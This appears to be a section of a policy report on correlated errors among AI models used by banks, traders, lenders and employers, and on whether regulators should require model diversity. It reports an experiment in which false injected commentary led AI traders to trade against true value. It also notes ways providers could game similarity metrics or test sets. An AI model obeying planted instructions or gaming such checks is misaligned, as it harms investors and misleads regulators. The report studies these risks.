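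Spiro also tested whether the models' errors spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts shortly before the launch with those from about three months later. The community's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict, but the shift was no longer statistically significant after he allowed for both the community and the models moving towards the truth.

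The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated one, and it covered a period when few forecasters could have relied on ChatGPT for long. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so a bank's customers might be much easier to influence.

People may also have influenced the models, which could have learned human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT, people already overestimated probabilities on similar topics to the models, with a correlation of 0.87. However, that correlation is based on only five topics, and the similarity disappeared in later questions, so this explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, replacing an AI model with a human reviewer may remove less of a shared bias than a regulator expects.

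### Bad answer keys and tempting wrong answers

If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. Suppose this explains 50 of the 120 identical answers in the earlier example. Removing those 50 questions from both counts leaves a real shared-error rate of 70 out of 150, or 47% instead of 60%. The count of questions that every model misses is even more sensitive to wrong keys, because a single one can make all the models look wrong.

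Wrong answer keys distort this measurement most for the best models, because they make few real mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on image recognition. For the five most accurate, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images whose labels the researchers' checks had flagged as wrong. By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answer keys explained little of the correlation between small models' numerical estimates.

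*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traces some faulty answers in newer benchmarks to older ones, so using several benchmarks may not avoid errors in the answer keys. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which stronger models disagreed with the key more often than weaker ones did. A panel of strong AI models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious answers to be wrong. The panel could share a mistake too, so people still need to check the flagged questions.

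Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) were more cautious for this reason in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. On 8.9% of 1,500 questions about images, all the readable answers from their three models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. They treated these questions only as candidates for human review.

Some questions also have a wrong option that attracts almost everyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A chance rate of 33% is too low for such questions. If 80% of wrong answers go to one option and 10% go to each of the other two, two models that err independently will match 66% of the time.

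Tieman and Markou dealt with this by estimating the chance rate for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36 models. This adjustment identifies pairs that are unusually alike but hides mistakes that every model makes. A regulator needs the measure both with and without it, because a mistake shared by every model is still a correlated failure, and switching suppliers will not fix it.

The order of the answer options can also create false matches between models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time. Two models with that bias would share many wrong answers regardless of what they had learned. Ali recommends reordering the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order.

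### Tests unlike the real task

Multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look rarer than it is, because when many models take part, at least one model usually guesses correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the models never all got the same question wrong. When they had to write their own answers, which is closer to most real work, they all failed on 10 questions (12.7%).

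Testing a base model alone can also miss errors that come from the product built on it. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined models that extract loan conditions from companies' annual reports. If a condition appears only in an attachment that the software never passes to the models, they all miss it and therefore agree. Regulators should therefore test the whole product, including its instructions and the documents it retrieves.

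In real use, often nobody knows the right answer in time. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing it. A bank could ask two models whether company A has more debt than company B, and separately whether it has less. If the debts are not equal, a model that answers yes to both questions is wrong on exactly one of them. If both models answer yes to both, they have made the same mistake. Counting these shared contradictions gives a minimum number of shared errors, because the check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

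Results also go out of date quickly. A provider's update can change which cases a model gets wrong, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again after each update. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Spiro tested, are now several generations old. Their correlation of 0.77 is evidence that separate companies can produce similar models, but it is not an estimate of the correlation between the models banks use today.

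### What to publish, and how often

Regulators could require providers or testing bodies to publish a standard set of results for each important task, such as screening payments or sorting CVs:

- The versions tested, the date and the number of cases.
- How often each pair was wrong together, and how often independent errors would have produced that.
- The shared-error rate where there are several wrong answers, with both chance rates.
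- How often every widely used model was wrong.

Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track error correlations continuously, and Goel and colleagues want developers to release models' answers to individual questions along with overall scores. The individual answers are more useful, because other researchers can check the answer key and calculate whichever measure they need. But providers could train their models on published questions, and a list of fraudulent payments that every model misses would help criminals. Regulators could publish rates of shared errors for current tests and release individual answers only for harmless questions that they no longer use.

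A regulator could sensibly run a full test every year and an extra one whenever a widely used model changes substantially. Running the tests is cheap. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 and Spiro's $20 to $30. The regulator needs to test a new model only once, because it can compare the model's answers with those already on file. Most of the money would go to writing realistic cases and having experts check the answers. Banks would also have to run the cases through their own systems, since an outside tester can't access them.

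There is no agreed threshold for when models are too similar, partly because researchers use different scales. CAPA cannot exceed 1, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores one pair of models at 0.80 and another at 2.40, where 0 means independence. Even on a single scale, a 60% shared-error rate is less remarkable when questions have four answer options than when they have ten. None of these studies links a particular rate to losses in a real market.

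A fixed limit would also be easy to game. A provider could lower its model's shared-error rate by making the model choose randomly among wrong answers, without improving its accuracy.

It would be safer to use the results to decide which models need closer investigation. One useful comparison is how closely a model agrees with itself when it answers the same question twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in two answers from the same model, compared with 0.591 for different models. If the errors of two suppliers' models had a correlation close to 0.906 on a bank's fraud checks, the bank would have little reason to rely on one to catch the other's mistakes.

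## Judging when similar behaviour does harm

Measuring how similarly firms' models behave does not show a regulator whether the similarity is harmful. If every trading system buys an underpriced share, the price moves closer to the share's real value. If the systems all misvalue the share in the same way, they behave just as similarly, but the price moves further from its real value and few traders remain to push it back.

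### Right together and wrong together

Ross and colleagues tested both cases with language models acting as traders. They divided each model's trades into two parts. The first part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value. If a share worth $120 costs $100, the $20 gap is a reason to buy. The second part, the remainder, reflects everything else that affects the order, such as recent price trends, market commentary or a shortage of cash. The remainder can include sensible reactions, such as to an analyst's opinion, as well as mistakes. But if many traders have similar remainders, these add up instead of cancelling out, and can push the price away from the true value.

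To see how similar the remainders were, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations, which varied in gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per situation and compared all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on tests of general ability had more similar remainders, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021 and the risk floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

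The finding about providers is weaker than it sounds. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven include only three pairs from the same provider. Three pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and Kim and colleagues found one on a leaderboard of 349 models. The finding about ability is stronger, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of them. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's random variation, so single decisions would probably be less alike than 0.48 suggests.

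Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and later fell to $90. In each run, all the AI traders were copies of one model and had an imprecise estimate of the true value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when AI traders made up more of the market.

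In another experiment, every AI trader also read eight comments each round, all of which said that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that the trader should use a lower figure. Suppose the share is worth $120 and costs $100. A trader that cuts $120 by 27.5% gets $87, so it sells when it should buy. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Ordinary comments with mixed opinions did no such harm, and all three models always traded in the right direction when they read those instead.

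| Model | Average pricing error without commentary | Orders in the right direction with false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (Flash with commentary) | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.10 | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best scores for general ability, did worst on both measures, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Its pricing error without commentary was larger because it placed smaller orders for a given gap, and the price took longer to catch up.

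The experiment with false commentary showed that a false message can make helpful traders harmful when they all read it and act on it, but not how often that would happen. The comments gave instructions as well as opinions, so the experiment tested obedience as much as judgement. The simulation also included no sceptics, and in a real market a trader who ignored the comments could buy the share cheaply, which would push the price back up. Ross and colleagues ran each combination only three times and never mixed different models in one market.

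### The same model or the same news

Different models can still fail together if they all read the same false story. An appendix to the paper by Ross and colleagues separates the variance of the remainder into a part that all traders share because of their surroundings (E), a part that only traders with the same family of models share (F), and a part unique to each trader. With very many traders, divided equally among k families, the unique part averages out:

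Risk floor = E + F/k

Suppose E is 0.2 and F is 0.3. The floor is 0.5 if everyone uses the same family, 0.35 with two families and 0.26 with five. Adding more families cannot bring it below 0.2. False commentary that everyone reads increases E, so switching some traders to another family would not remove its effect.

In the simulated market, E arose mainly because all the traders started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of money or shares at about the same time. Real firms can have this problem too, as the quantitative funds with overlapping holdings did in August 2007, and a regulator who looks only at models would miss it.

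### How often everyone would have to be wrong

Suppose AI traders halve the average pricing error on a normal day, but make it six times as large on a day when everyone believes the same false story. Six is the middle of the range that Ross and colleagues found, and the halving is an assumption. If the error without AI traders is 1 and a share p of days are bad, the average error with them is:

0.5 × (1 − p) + 6p

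This equals 1 when p is about 9%, so by this measure AI traders help unless everyone is wrong on more than about one day in eleven.

But one large error usually does more damage than several small ones, because it can force traders who have borrowed money to sell. A common way to give large errors more weight is to square them:

0.25 × (1 − p) + 36p

The break-even point is now about 2%, or one day in 48. Two regulators could therefore agree on how often models fail together and still disagree about whether to intervene, if one cares about ordinary prices and the other about crashes. Nobody has a good estimate of p for a real market.

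### Traders that don't follow the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), reports a more reassuring result. Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal, white or blue, that was right 70% of the time. The traders took turns in groups of eight, and everyone could see the earlier trades.

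In one version, the price adjusted fully after each trade, so traders always did best by following their own signals. In the other, the price adjusted slowly, so traders sometimes did better by copying earlier ones. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with language models. They tested four models, using the same one for every trader in a group.

| | Humans | Average of four models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
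|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, price adjusted fully | 46% | 61% | 71% | 37% | 98% | 38% |
| Followed own signal, price adjusted slowly | 51% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Copied the crowd after a prompt that this was best, price adjusted slowly | not tested | 47% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Traded against the signal when its colours were misleading, price adjusted fully | not tested | 25% | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% |

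On average, the models followed their own signals much more than the professionals did. In the main experiment they never copied the crowd. When they made the same trade regardless of their own signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI could reduce the herding that leads to price bubbles, though they call the implications for real markets speculative.

The models often avoided the crowd because of a mistake, however. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales, and a model with a bad signal still wanted to buy. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset must be worth 30. It had ignored what the earlier sales revealed. Starting from a 15.52% chance, as the price implied, the right calculation is:

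0.3 × 0.1552 / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) = 0.073

The asset was therefore worth about 7.3, and the model should have sold.

The models' mistaken reluctance to copy the crowd, which Hansen and Lee found, can steady a market, but it lowers profits. In the version with slow prices, the models' expected profit was 3.8 units per decision. When the prompt stated that copying the crowd was best, their expected profit rose to about 15 and three of the four models often herded. Firms therefore have a strong incentive to remove this reluctance, so regulators should not count on it persisting in commercial products.

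### What the average hides

The averages also hide differences that are important for correlated failure. When the price adjusted fully, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed their own signals less often than the professionals did. They mostly followed their signals for one colour and stayed out of the market for the other. This is fairly harmless, but the results with misleading colours are more worrying.

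Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad news, and explained this to the models. On average, the four models traded in the wrong direction about 25% of the time. If each had independently made this mistake in a quarter of cases, all four would have made it together in only 0.4% of cases. In fact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded in the wrong direction every time, and the others almost never did. If everyone in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would have bought on all bad news and sold on all good news.

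The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake in that version, so the flaw may disappear as models improve. But a regulator who sees only an average error rate cannot tell whether every model occasionally makes a mistake or one popular model always makes it. Each model's results and market share would show the difference.

Hansen and Lee also measured only one kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information to imitate others. Each of their traders had a separate signal. If a hundred real systems all act on the same news feed, they will all buy at once, although none of them has herded by this definition. The study is therefore good evidence about imitation among these models, but it does not contradict Ross and colleagues, whose traders failed because they shared a false signal.

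### A run on a fund

Investors may act alike because of imitation or shared news, but also because of what they expect each other to do. For example, they may withdraw money from a sound fund because they expect others to withdraw first. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests how two types of AI behave in that situation.

Fifty investors each own one share of a fund, and thirty of them can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. The fund must sell assets at a discount to pay them, which hurts those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets:

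2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do, so it is sensible to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave. When θ is below 0.5 it is always best to leave, and when it is above about 0.77 it is always best to stay.

One type of AI investor used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Over 500,000 rounds, these investors learned what each choice tended to pay. They always ended up acting together, switching from withdrawing to staying when θ reached about 0.56.

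The researchers then made the fund risky. Its investments now paid 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, so the average return was unchanged. The Q-learners now withdrew when θ was below about 0.85, even from very good funds. They did this because of how they update their estimates. After each round, the new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. At a θ of 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody withdraws, but five failures in a row reduce an accurate estimate to 0.94, which is less than the guaranteed payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The investor then withdraws and seldom tries staying again, so it rarely learns that its estimate is too low.

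Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. When the fund fails, every investor who stayed loses at the same moment, so they can all learn the same wrong lesson without copying one another.

The other type of AI consisted of thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model with identical instructions. The risk of failure made almost no difference to them, because they calculated the average payoff correctly. But when the best choice depended on what others would do, the copies disagreed, even with the model set to give the least random answers possible. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some prepared for the worst.

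Using the same model therefore does not guarantee the same action, at least when a decision is finely balanced. This is a problem for any rule that treats a shared model as proof of shared behaviour. But the disagreement may not reassure the fund's manager, who cannot easily plan for withdrawals that depend on tiny differences in how each copy reasons.

Giving the copies slightly different private estimates of θ made them more predictable. They all reasoned that investors with estimates below a certain level would leave, so their choices differed only because their estimates did. At a θ of 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left. The Q-learners' behaviour also changed when a failed fund still paid 0.75 instead of nothing. They no longer withdrew when staying was always best.

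The experiment included only one language model, and the two types of AI never played together. Commercial trading systems are also much more complex than these Q-learners. Still, the results suggest that a register of AI use would be more useful if it recorded whether each system learns from its own gains and losses, as well as the name of the model. Two systems that learn this way can develop the same excessive caution after the same bad year.

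### What real portfolios show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for the effects of AI in the holdings that large US investment managers report every quarter. They compared portfolios with a measure that is 0 when two managers own none of the same shares and 1 when they own the same shares in the same proportions. The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. The similarity measure reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the COVID-19 crisis.

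This is a modest rise, and many things besides AI could have caused it. Meng and Chen chose late 2016 as the start of the AI period because asset managers began using deep learning around then. The period ends weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about today's language models.

To separate the effect of AI from other causes, the researchers needed a factor that made some managers more likely to adopt AI but did not otherwise affect how similar their portfolios became. They combined the proportion of each manager's 2013–15 portfolio invested in the fifty most widely held securities with how alike other managers' portfolios were becoming. The method works only if an early preference for popular securities made portfolios more alike solely by encouraging the use of AI.

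That is hard to believe, because managers who already owned the most popular shares could have become more alike just by keeping them while those companies grew. Meng and Chen allowed for the size of managers' holdings in the largest companies and for index-tracking funds, and ran six further checks. For example, the method did not predict similarity before 2016, and replacing AI with other fashionable topics such as blockchain gave weak results. Meng and Chen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

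Their estimate of the danger depends on a further step. In their model, AI traders' errors move prices, and the changed prices then affect companies' real value, for instance by making it more expensive to borrow. If each round of this feedback adds a fraction r of the previous one, an initial loss grows by a total factor of:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes the worst losses 18–54% larger. They calculate r from the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals, the strength of the feedback from prices to value, and how far a trade moves the price. The strength of the feedback is the hardest to measure. They infer a value of 0.28 from how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value, but admit that slow and perfectly rational learning would produce the same pattern. If the true feedback were zero, r would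 also be zero, and in their model there would be no amplification, however similar the AI systems were.

Another test is more informative about whether AI users fail together. If borrowing causes the trouble in a crisis, firms should sell at different speeds and their returns should spread out. In turbulent periods, the spread was 41% larger among managers who did not report using AI but only 8% larger among those who did, and the 8% increase could easily be chance. This fits the idea that AI users make similar errors in both calm and turbulent periods, but the sample contained few turbulent quarters. Quarterly reports also don't show what happens within a day, and the paper's figures for fast market crashes come from its model rather than from records of trades.

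### How central banks see it

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which sets out its views in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), examined in November what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. According to Business Quarter, the committee warned that these agents could make markets more volatile and put pressure on firms' access to cash as their use spreads in payments, trading and investment services.

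That warning is consistent with the Committee's view that agents still do little systemically important work. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, the harm from false commentary grew with the AI traders' share of the market, so a flaw that is tolerable at today's level of use can be dangerous when use grows. Christine Lagarde's warning that firms with similar models could react alike also describes a possible failure, not an observed one. No central bank has published a level of use at which its judgement would change, and the experiments are too simple to establish one.

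Waiting for a failure would be a poor way to find the level at which similar behaviour does harm. During a market fall, supervisors usually cannot tell whether the models are right, because nobody can observe the true value of a share. But they can find out beforehand what information the models use and who would be free to trade against them.

### A test for each sector

Four questions can help a regulator decide where similar behaviour deserves attention:

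- Do the systems rely on the same inputs?
- How quickly do their decisions take effect?
- Can anyone undo a mistake?
- Who bears the cost?

The table applies these questions to five uses of AI. The answers are judgements, and they could change with the product.

| Use | Shared inputs | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares | News, prices and research | Seconds to days | Prices may recover, but those who had to sell keep their losses | Investors and their lenders |
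| Moving savings between banks or funds | News about the same institution | Minutes to days | Rarely, if the bank fails or the fund sells assets cheaply | Savers who stay, and the public if it pays for a rescue |
| Screening payments for fraud | Records of past fraud | Minutes to hours | Usually, if staff can release payments in time | Customers and the bank |
| Approving loans | Credit records | Days to weeks | Partly, if another lender judges differently | Rejected borrowers |
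| Choosing job applicants | CVs and shared test results | Weeks to months | Seldom, because the employer fills the job | Rejected applicants |

AI systems that move customers' savings look like the most urgent case for a financial regulator. Their decisions can take effect before anyone intervenes, each withdrawal gives other savers a reason to leave, and a failed bank cannot simply reopen if the systems turn out to have been wrong. Share trading can be even faster, but traders with spare money can profit from correcting an error, and a trading halt can give them time to do so. The danger in share trading is greatest when those traders rely on the same false information or are too indebted to buy.

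Payment screening is fast too, but a wrongly held payment usually does limited damage if staff release it the same afternoon. The harm depends heavily on whether enough staff are available when every bank has the same problem. A bank that planned to review a few hundred payments a day may not be able to review a million.

Hiring is slow and unlikely to threaten a whole economy, so a regulator who considered only systemic risk would give it the lowest priority. But employers have little chance to discover their mistakes, because they never see how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Lenders have the same problem with rejected borrowers. Like the Q-learners that stopped staying in the fund, employers and lenders avoid the choice that would show them they were wrong. The people harmed cannot see the other rejections or change the model, which is a good reason for a labour or consumer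 regulator to act even where a central bank would not.

Regulators can also use the test to avoid imposing needless rules on firms. If a hundred banks use the same model to summarise meetings, they depend on the same supplier and probably get some of the same errors. But staff can correct a bad summary, and one bank's mistake gives the others no reason to sell assets or turn customers away.

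## Requiring deployers to use different models

If firms fail together because their models are alike, a regulator could require them to use different ones. Such a *diversity requirement* can be as light as making firms report which model they use or as heavy as limiting how many firms may use the same model. The main argument for intervening is that each firm picks the model that works best for itself and has no reason to consider the risk its choice creates for others.

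### How careful banks become identical

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed that when banks all spread their risks in the same way, each bank can become safer while the system becomes more dangerous.

In a simple example, two banks each invest €100 million and fail if they lose more than €6 million. They can buy two assets whose losses are independent. In any year, each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 2% chance of losing a fifth.

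If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. A bank that splits its money equally loses only €5 million when one asset falls by a tenth and the other holds its value, so it survives. Its chance of failing drops to 4.6%, the lowest of any split. But if both banks do this, they own the same portfolio and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

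Splitting the money is still better for society unless a double failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one. If it does, the regulator has a dilemma, because making the system safer means asking each bank to more than double its risk of failing. Beale and colleagues suggested giving banks incentives to diversify differently from one another.

The same can happen with AI. If every bank buys the two leading models and acts on their combined answer, each bank is less exposed to either provider's mistakes, but all the banks make the same decisions. A badly drafted rule could therefore make each bank diversify its models while making the banks more similar to one another.

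### Disclosure and second suppliers

The lightest option is to require disclosure. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), which models the effects of AI on financial markets, proposes that systemically important firms report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their usual risk figures. A supervisor could compare the reports with providers' customer records, but measuring similarity properly would require access to the models' proprietary details. A firm could also inflate its ratio by counting several products built on one base model as separate models.

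*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes transparency as the most feasible first stage of policy, followed by monitoring how similar models are. Disclosure alone might not lead firms to use more varied models, though, because a bank that learns that most of its competitors use a certain model may take that as a recommendation.

A stronger rule would require firms whose failure would disrupt others to have a second model supplier for critical tasks, such as making payments. A contract with another provider is little evidence that a firm can use the second model, so the supervisor should make the firm process an ordinary day's work on it. The easiest way to evade the rule is to buy the same base model through a reseller, which a supervisor can catch only if firms have to disclose the base model each product uses.

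The cost of a second supplier falls hardest on small firms. Suppose connecting, testing and maintaining the second model costs €500,000 a year. A bank that makes 50 million automated decisions a year would pay one cent for each, while a lender that makes 50,000 would pay €10. An exemption for small lenders would make sense if the aim is to keep payments running, because a few large banks handle most payments.

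### Limits on one model's share

A regulator could also cap the share of decisions that any one model makes in a market. Suppose ten lenders of equal size are subject to a cap of 30%, and four of them choose the same model. One has to give it up, although none of them did anything unreasonable. The regulator could let the earliest users keep the model or auction the right to use it. Either way, small or new lenders would probably lose out and have to compete using a model they consider worse.

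Checking compliance would require a register of base models that records how many decisions each one makes. Providers could evade the cap by selling lightly altered versions of the same model under separate names, or by training a new model on the old one's answers.

Requiring different models may not achieve much, even if deployers comply honestly. Bommasani and colleagues warn that existing measures of market concentration do not accurately capture how often the same person is rejected everywhere. In their hiring data, even different models tended to reject the same people. Using different models also does not prevent errors that come from a shared source of information, such as a false story that every trading model reads.

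A cap might not make hiring fairer. Hedden and Raghavan, who doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without a job, think that concerns about people's agency provide reasons both for and against sharing one. An applicant who proves a shared model wrong could have the mistake corrected everywhere at once, instead of contesting each rejection separately.

### Charging for similarity

A financial regulator could make a popular model more expensive to use instead of banning it. Suppose a supervisor adds up to €50 million to a bank's capital requirement, in proportion to the correlation between its model's errors and those of other banks' models. A correlation of 0.8 adds €40 million and a correlation of 0.3 adds €15 million. If each euro of extra capital costs the bank eight cents a year, switching from the more correlated model to the less correlated one saves €2 million a year. A bank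 that gains more than that from the popular model can keep using it and bear the higher capital cost.

This rule is the most elegant on the list and probably the hardest to administer. A bank's capital charge could rise just because a competitor switched to the same model. The supervisor would also need an official measure of how similar models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that findings of excessive agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Researchers can publish several results, but a capital charge needs a single number, and banks would have millions of euros at stake in how the supervisor calculates it.

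Banks could game the charge by adding random errors to their models, which would make the models less similar but also less accurate. If the supervisor tried to prevent this by approving a list of acceptable models, banks might concentrate on the models on that list. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites a similar warning from the Financial Stability Board that overly prescriptive diversity rules could make firms more alike by narrowing the range of algorithms they may use. A diversity requirement would also give banks an excuse to choose whichever model makes their loans look safest, the behaviour that led the Basel Committee to harmonise banks' risk models.

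Competition policy would change the market without imposing rules on deployers. Authorities could block mergers between providers, prohibit exclusive contracts and make it easier for customers to move their data and software to another provider. They already know how to investigate such cases, but the cases take years, and a large provider can avoid merger rules by supplying its base model to a rival instead of buying the rival. More competition also doesn't guarantee that models will make different mistakes, as Fitch's growth in the credit ratings market suggests.

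Public money might be better spent on adding information that existing models lack than on adding suppliers. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* suggests subsidising specialised systems that learn from less common data or serve minority communities. For example, a lender that trains its model on the repayment records of people without a conventional credit history may be able to recognise creditworthy borrowers whom every other lender rejects.

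### What the European committee proposed

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system. In the December 2025 report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues rank model uniformity third among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the dependence on a few providers. Their main proposals do not include an obligation for banks to use different models. They prefer a mix of competition policy, consumer protection and changes to existing financial rules:

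- Authorities would recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements, for instance to allow for more frequent cyber-attacks and faster withdrawals of deposits. A supervisor could also require more capital from a particular bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently.
- Labels would tell customers when and how a financial product uses AI.
- Providers would need "skin in the game", meaning that they would bear some of the losses their systems cause.
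- Institutions that use AI would have to show that they are sophisticated enough to understand the risks.
- Supervisors would get more staff and computing resources, and ideally their own AI systems, with EU authorities pooling some of the cost.

These proposals would affect model homogeneity only indirectly. If a label disclosed the use of AI but did not name the model, investors could not tell from it whether two funds depend on the same one. Making providers bear losses might do more. If a faulty model cost 100 banks €1 million each on the same day and its provider had to pay half, the provider would owe €50 million, which gives it good reason to consider how many banks depend on its model. But the largest providers can most easily afford such a liability, so the rule could drive smaller ones out of the market. Cecchetti and colleagues add that legal responsibility for harm caused by AI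 would first have to be settled. They also warn that insurers might sell protection against these losses and build up a new concentration of risk themselves.

The report says existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities recalibrate them, but it also says model uniformity and concentration among providers may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. It does not specify those changes. It notes that changing providers is expensive and that legal uncertainty about AI may favour large firms, both of which count against a strict diversity requirement.

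### When a less accurate mix is better

A diversity requirement has a direct cost if it pushes firms towards weaker models. Suppose two lenders can either share a model that is wrong in 5% of cases or use two different models that are each wrong in 7%. With the shared model, both lenders are wrong in 5% of cases and there are no cases where only one is. With different models whose errors have correlation ρ:

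Chance that both are wrong = 0.07² + ρ × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0049 + 0.0651ρ

This is below 5% if ρ is less than about 0.69. But different models also produce cases where only one lender is wrong, so the better choice depends on how much worse it is for both lenders to be wrong than for only one.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Different models are better if a joint error costs more than |
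|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 13.0% | 2.9 times a single error |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 6.5% | 5.2 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0% | 3.9% | Never better |

If two errors together are twice as bad as one, the shared model is always better because it makes fewer mistakes. This roughly describes a fraud check where staff can release a wrongly held payment the same afternoon. But for a sound borrower who needs only one loan, one wrongful rejection does little harm, while two leave the borrower without a loan. For that borrower, the less accurate mix of models is better if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.69.

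Real correlations could be above or below that threshold. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.26 to 0.36 between models that judged whether claims were true, while Spiro found 0.77 between models that forecast events. Neither task is lending, so a regulator would have to measure the correlation for the models that lenders could switch to before requiring any lender to accept more errors.

### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

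The best-known test of whether separately developed systems make independent mistakes comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system follows the majority of their answers. Engineers have also used pairs of programs as a check. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much for too long. If failures are independent, three programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would produce a wrong majority only about three times in a million.

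*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

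The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Using programs from two universities did not help, because every shared fault the researchers had analysed by then appeared in programs from both. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The students had independently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

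Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper concluded that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate their system's reliability, not that the method was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains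 them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

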